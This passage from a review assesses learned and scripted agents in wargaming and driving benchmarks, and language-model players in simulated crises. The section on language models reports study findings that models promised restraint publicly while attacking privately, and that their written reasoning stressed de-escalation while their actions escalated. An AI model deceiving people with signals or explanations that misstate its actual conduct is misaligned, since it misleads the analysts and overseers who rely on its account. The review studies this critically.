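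The staff can also use learning to check each plan, by training a new Red to beat it. A Red trained against the feint should learn to hold its reserve back, which would cut the feint's success rate to about 20% and reverse the ranking. That figure isn't a forecast either, because this Red has trained on thousands of games against the same plan, while a real commander normally wouldn't know the plan in advance. The two tests give a range of 20% to 90% for the feint's success rate, and someone still has to judge where the real opponent falls within it.

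A similar reversal has happened in research on self-driving cars. The nuPlan benchmark scores planners, the programs that decide how a test car drives. In its standard version, the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts each car's speed to the car in front. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the cars that interact most with the test car. Their new agents used a neural network fitted to recorded driving, not trained by RL. The scores on a set of difficult scenarios were:

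| Planner | Scripted traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| Replay of the recorded human driver | 68.80 | 85.85 |

A developer would choose the rule-based planner after testing with scripted traffic, but the other planner after testing with learned traffic. On a random set of scenarios, the rule-based planner stayed ahead with both kinds of traffic, but its lead shrank from 8.4 points with scripted traffic to 2.2 with learned traffic. *CaRL* (2025) also reports that PDM-Closed leads Diffusion-Planner by about 10 points in scripted traffic that reacts to the test car.

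Peng and colleagues suggest that rule-based planners benefit from the simple behaviour of scripted traffic. This is plausible for PDM-Closed, which is itself built on the Intelligent Driver Model. But a learned planner can still outperform a rule-based one in scripted traffic, as *CaRL*'s did against PDM-Closed.

The new traffic may also be biased. Cars outside the selected group repeat their recorded movements, which favors a planner that imitates recorded drivers, and most of all a replay of the recorded driver. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of traffic agents can determine which planner looks better, but it doesn't establish which would do better on real roads.

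### An assistant that looks for enemy responses

Chance, Pender and colleagues describe a prototype "AI assistant" for Blue commanders in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a paper published by NATO's Science and Technology Organization. The user defines a scenario, and a Red force learns through RL to defeat Blue in it. The aim is to find the enemy courses of action that would do the most damage, including some that the staff might not have considered.

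The researchers tried it on two invented scenarios. The first ran in Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial simulator that several armed forces use. Blue follows the same plan in every game, sending two groups of tanks and a frigate to seize a stretch of coast, and succeeds within an hour if Red does nothing. Red's main advantage is its six F-35 fighters, and it can win only by learning to concentrate their bombs on the tanks.

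Chance and colleagues added a reward for curiosity to encourage unusual plans. A second network predicted what would happen next, and Red received a larger reward when the prediction was wrong. With both this reward and the ordinary one, Red won 85% of its games and outperformed agents that received only one of them.

In the second scenario, Red's aircraft must destroy Blue's armour before the armour can capture two bridges. The trained Red agent won 91% of 200 games, compared with 27% for a user-defined plan. That difference is too large to be due to chance. However, the comparison involves only one human plan, and the paper doesn't explain how the user drew it up, so the result doesn't establish that the agent plans better than experienced officers.

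A high win rate for Red is a useful warning about a fixed Blue plan, but it isn't the probability that Blue would lose a real battle. In the coastal scenario, Blue follows its plan whatever Red does, but a real commander who saw the tanks under heavy attack could change it. If the staff changed the plan in advance, they would probably have to train Red again. Training and evaluation took about 36 hours for the coastal scenario and 16 for the other.

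The bridge scenario ran in a simpler simulator that leaves out fuel, fatigue and morale, so Chance and colleagues intend the assistant to work alongside a more detailed simulator. They also warn that a real Red commander might not accept the risks their agent took. The reward probably encouraged those risks. Each Red unit earned a point for every Blue unit it destroyed, and another if it was still alive when Red had destroyed all of Blue's armour, but losing an aircraft carried no separate penalty.

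The assistant explains Red's behaviour with an interactive heatmap, which shows where each unit spent its time over many games, and a playback tool, which shows single games step by step. Playback showed that Red's aircraft waited at the edge of Blue's missile range until they could all attack the air defences together. A Blue officer could understand this tactic and prepare for it without knowing anything about neural networks.

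The tools give less convincing evidence of why the agent acts as it does. The heatmap showed Red's fighters gathering in the south-west, where they shot down Blue aircraft sent to destroy a satellite ground station. Chance and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to protect the station because its satellite provided valuable information. But the fighters also earned a point for each aircraft they shot down, so they might have gone there even if the station had been useless. The researchers could test this by switching off the satellite's reports and training Red again, or by moving the station and watching where the fighters went, but they report doing neither.

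The paper also reports no test with commanders or analysts. A military adviser helped design the scenarios, but the developers interpreted the heatmaps and playbacks. The paper leaves use by planners to future work. The study therefore shows that RL can find strong responses to a Blue plan in these simulators, but not whether seeing those responses would help an officer choose a better plan.

### The dispute over AI in wargames

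Advocates of learned agents hope these agents will let staffs examine more plans, more quickly and against more capable opponents. Black and Darken (2023), in *Scaling intelligent agent combat behaviors through hierarchical reinforcement learning*, argue that armed forces must keep investing in AI for wargaming to remain competitive with technologically advanced opponents. They concede that RL had not yet reached human level in the long, complex tasks typical of combat simulation. Their later hybrid agent for Atlatl beat a scripted opponent, but they did not test it against people.

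Another argument for software players is practical. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that senior officers can rarely spare a day for a game. Chinese or Russian players with government connections are even harder to recruit.

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, reject the idea that more technology makes a wargame more rigorous. All three work in the wargaming department of the US Naval War College. They see a wargame as a way to explore how people make decisions under stress and with incomplete information, not as a predictive model. They have several objections to handing parts of it to software:

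- People tend to accept a computer's ruling without question, which researchers call automation bias, whereas they can argue with a human adjudicator, the person who decides the result of an engagement.
- Detailed charts and probabilities look scientific even when they rest on speculative data about future wars.
- Players may try to "beat the machine" instead of thinking about a real enemy, and commanders may change war plans to defeat a contrived model of that enemy.

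The river crossing is an example of the last danger, and it involved a script. Compton and colleagues also give a scripted simulation as their example of a misleading model. It programs the behaviour of every enemy platform, and its doubtful assumptions compound over days of combat. The combined behaviour of scripted agents can be as hard to work out from their rules as the traffic queue was, so staffs can't answer the objection by choosing scripts over neural networks.

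An opponent that adapts would make it harder to win by repeating one trick, which partly addresses the worry about beating the machine. But two plans tested against it might not face the same opponent. Staffs could use a frozen opponent to compare plans and a newly trained one to look for weaknesses in the plan they prefer.

Some of the objections apply to software that decides outcomes, not software that plays the enemy. Matlin and colleagues treat players and adjudicators as separate roles, and software can fill either. A staff worried about automation bias could keep human adjudicators and still let a learned agent propose enemy moves. Compton and colleagues themselves accept several supporting uses. Simulations run before a game could give adjudicators a range of likely results for common engagements, and models could calculate which sensors detect which units. AI could also help analysts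 sort through notes after the game.

Wargames between people also have weaknesses. ARI, an advocacy group, complains in *Midway to Milliseconds: Wargaming the Next Technology Revolution* that they are hard to replicate and lack measures of effectiveness. An officer playing the enemy also relies on assumptions about that enemy, and nobody can replay the same officer 10,000 times to find out how much those assumptions affect the result. But the officer can explain a decision and respond to criticism.

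The weight these objections deserve depends partly on how often automation bias occurs in wargames and how much harm it does. Compton and colleagues report no experiment on either question, so their warning is reasonable but remains a professional judgement. The win rates that Chance and colleagues report are not evidence either way, because they measure how well an agent fights and not how people use its results.

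### Language models that give reasons

A language-model player can also generate explanations of its decisions and answer questions about them, but its explanations may not describe what produced those decisions. This limits the apparent advantage of combining a learned agent's adaptability with a script's readability.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint and then attack. An analyst who relied on the public signals could be badly misled, although such deception also occurs in real crises.

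The models' behaviour depended heavily on the type of scenario. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one. Each figure comes from at most eight games, so the exact percentages mean little, but someone who had watched only the games without a deadline would have expected GPT-5.2 to be far more passive under a deadline than it was.

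Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, and Payne designed the study partly to help find out whether such reasons inform decisions or "merely accompany them". Checking that the reasons fit the actions can't settle this, because a model might have acted the same way whatever it had written. A stronger test would be to edit the reasoning and see whether the action changes, much as Bush and colleagues edited their Sokoban agent's memory.

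*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six language models with groups of students in four crisis exercises from US universities. In each round, players chose one economic, one security and one political action for each country or organisation, from lists of three to six options. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Random guessing would have matched the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

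The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models reason less like people as a crisis develops. The wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures. The students also discussed the first round's results before starting the second, while the published prompt calls for both rounds in a single answer. Agreement with students doesn't measure good judgement either, so a model that disagreed with them may have chosen better or worse.

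All six models, like the students, chose more severe actions in the second round. Yet the most common main theme in every model's explanations was strategic stability and de-escalation, which accounted for roughly a third of them. Someone who read only the explanations could overlook the escalation. This doesn't prove that the reasons were false, because the category included deterrence, which can be an honest reason for a harsh action.

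Older models could also be inconsistent when the situation stayed the same. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that all five models it tested gave recommendations that differed in substance, not just in wording. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), models and human experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions in a wargame. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or state the team's actions directly. These effects may be larger or smaller in newer models, but an analyst using any language model should still repeat each game and vary the prompt.

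A recent exercise suggests that such players also have trouble following rules. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a wargame that the centre ran in November 2025, played entirely by language models. The models produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. A convincing account can hide an illegal move from the reader. When people and models later worked together, putting the rules into a more structured format made the models follow them significantly better. The centre's short account gives no figures.

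### What researchers have measured instead of decisions

None of these studies included the most direct test, which would give commanders or analysts the same decision to make, some with results from scripted agents and others with results from learned ones, and compare the quality of their choices. The Joint Warfare Centre's exercise came closest, since people used AI during a wargame, but its published findings cover teaching, adjudication and following rules, not whether the players made better decisions.

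The other evidence is indirect because it covers only some of the steps from action to decision. Chance and colleagues measured how often their agent won. In Toubman's study, instructors judged whether simulated fighters behaved suitably for training. Peng and colleagues measured how changing the traffic agents affected the ranking of planners. None of these studies required anyone to act on the results.

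Studies of how people respond to agents are also indirect evidence, because their participants were not doing an analyst's task. Anderson and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people predict an agent in a small strategy game, and the Hanabi experiments measured scores and preferences when people played alongside an agent. An analyst has to decide how far a simulated result applies to the real world, and could still choose the wrong plan in the river example after predicting every move of the scripted Red.

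A stronger simulated opponent doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice either. If the staff saw results only from the Red that had trained against the feint, they would attack directly. That would be a mistake if the real commander would fall for the feint more than about 57% of the time.
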